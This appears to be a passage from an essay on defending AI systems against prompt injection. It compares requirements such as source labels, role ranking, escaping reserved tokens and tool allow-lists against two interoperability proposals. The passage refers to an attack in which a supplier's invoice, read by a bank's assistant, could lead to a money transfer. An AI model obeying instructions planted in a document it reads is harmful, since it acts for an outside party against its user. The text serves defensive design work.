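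This suggests sharing evaluations more freely than training data. Developers can use the same evaluation to find a weakness and still fix it in different ways, particularly if the organisers keep some of the attacks private. Developers with little money might still be better off with shared training data, because a model with the same weaknesses as others can be safer than one with no training against injection.

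Common labels would also help software that doesn't rely on the model. David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. If every gateway preserved a label marking the invoice as a supplier's text, the bank's software could automatically withdraw the transfer tool when the assistant opened the invoice. Unlike the model, that software has a parser, so it could enforce the label even if the model ignored it.

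### What a security-minded standard would have to specify

The table compares a list of requirements with the two existing proposals, Open Responses and the IETF draft by Chen and colleagues.

| Requirement | Can a test verify it? | Open Responses | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank every pair of roles, and earlier messages against later ones | the written rule, but not the model's obedience | no | no |
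| Label text by its source, including documents inside a user's message | yes | partly: tool output is a separate type of item | no |
| Say who may set a label, and remove labels set by anyone else | yes | no | for users' identities only |
| Keep message text from becoming reserved tokens, including tool markers | yes | no | no |
| Preserve role and position during conversion, or return an error | yes | no | no |
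| Distinguish replies the model wrote from those the caller supplied | yes | no | no |
| Block calls to tools outside a permitted list | yes | yes | no |
| Reject a request with a security label the server doesn't recognise | yes | no | no |
| Publish results against attackers who adapt, with the number of attempts | the reporting, but not future resistance | no | no |

Parts of the proposals could be adapted to supply the missing rules. Chen and colleagues require routers to accept user-identifying headers only from a trusted authentication gateway, and recommend removing any that a client sends. The same rule would suit source labels, because a supplier shouldn't be able to mark an invoice as the bank's own text. Their draft also has the router report which provider and model answered, so the bank could at least record when a conversation had moved from one to another. In the draft's example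 of a switch after a failure, the router reports that it preserved the context, but the draft doesn't define preserving context as keeping each message's role and rank.

Open Responses lets callers turn off truncation, and a conversation that is too long must then produce an error instead of silently losing messages. A standard could apply the same principle to roles by requiring a gateway to refuse any request whose system message it can't deliver in its original position.

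Extensions need the same care. Open Responses lets providers add their own item types, prefixed with the provider's name, and suggests that clients ignore types they don't know. That is sensible for an item that reports response times, but a server that ignored a label marking text as untrusted would silently remove the protection. Website certificates have a better rule for such cases. An extension can be marked "critical", and software that doesn't understand that extension must reject the certificate.

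The order of adoption may be the hardest part to arrange. Open Responses recommends considering features for the standard once they are widely adopted among frontier models. Each server could adopt escaping and error rules on its own and benefit immediately. A new role for untrusted text is harder to introduce, because gateways have little reason to carry it until models are trained to handle it, and model developers have little reason to train for it until applications send it.
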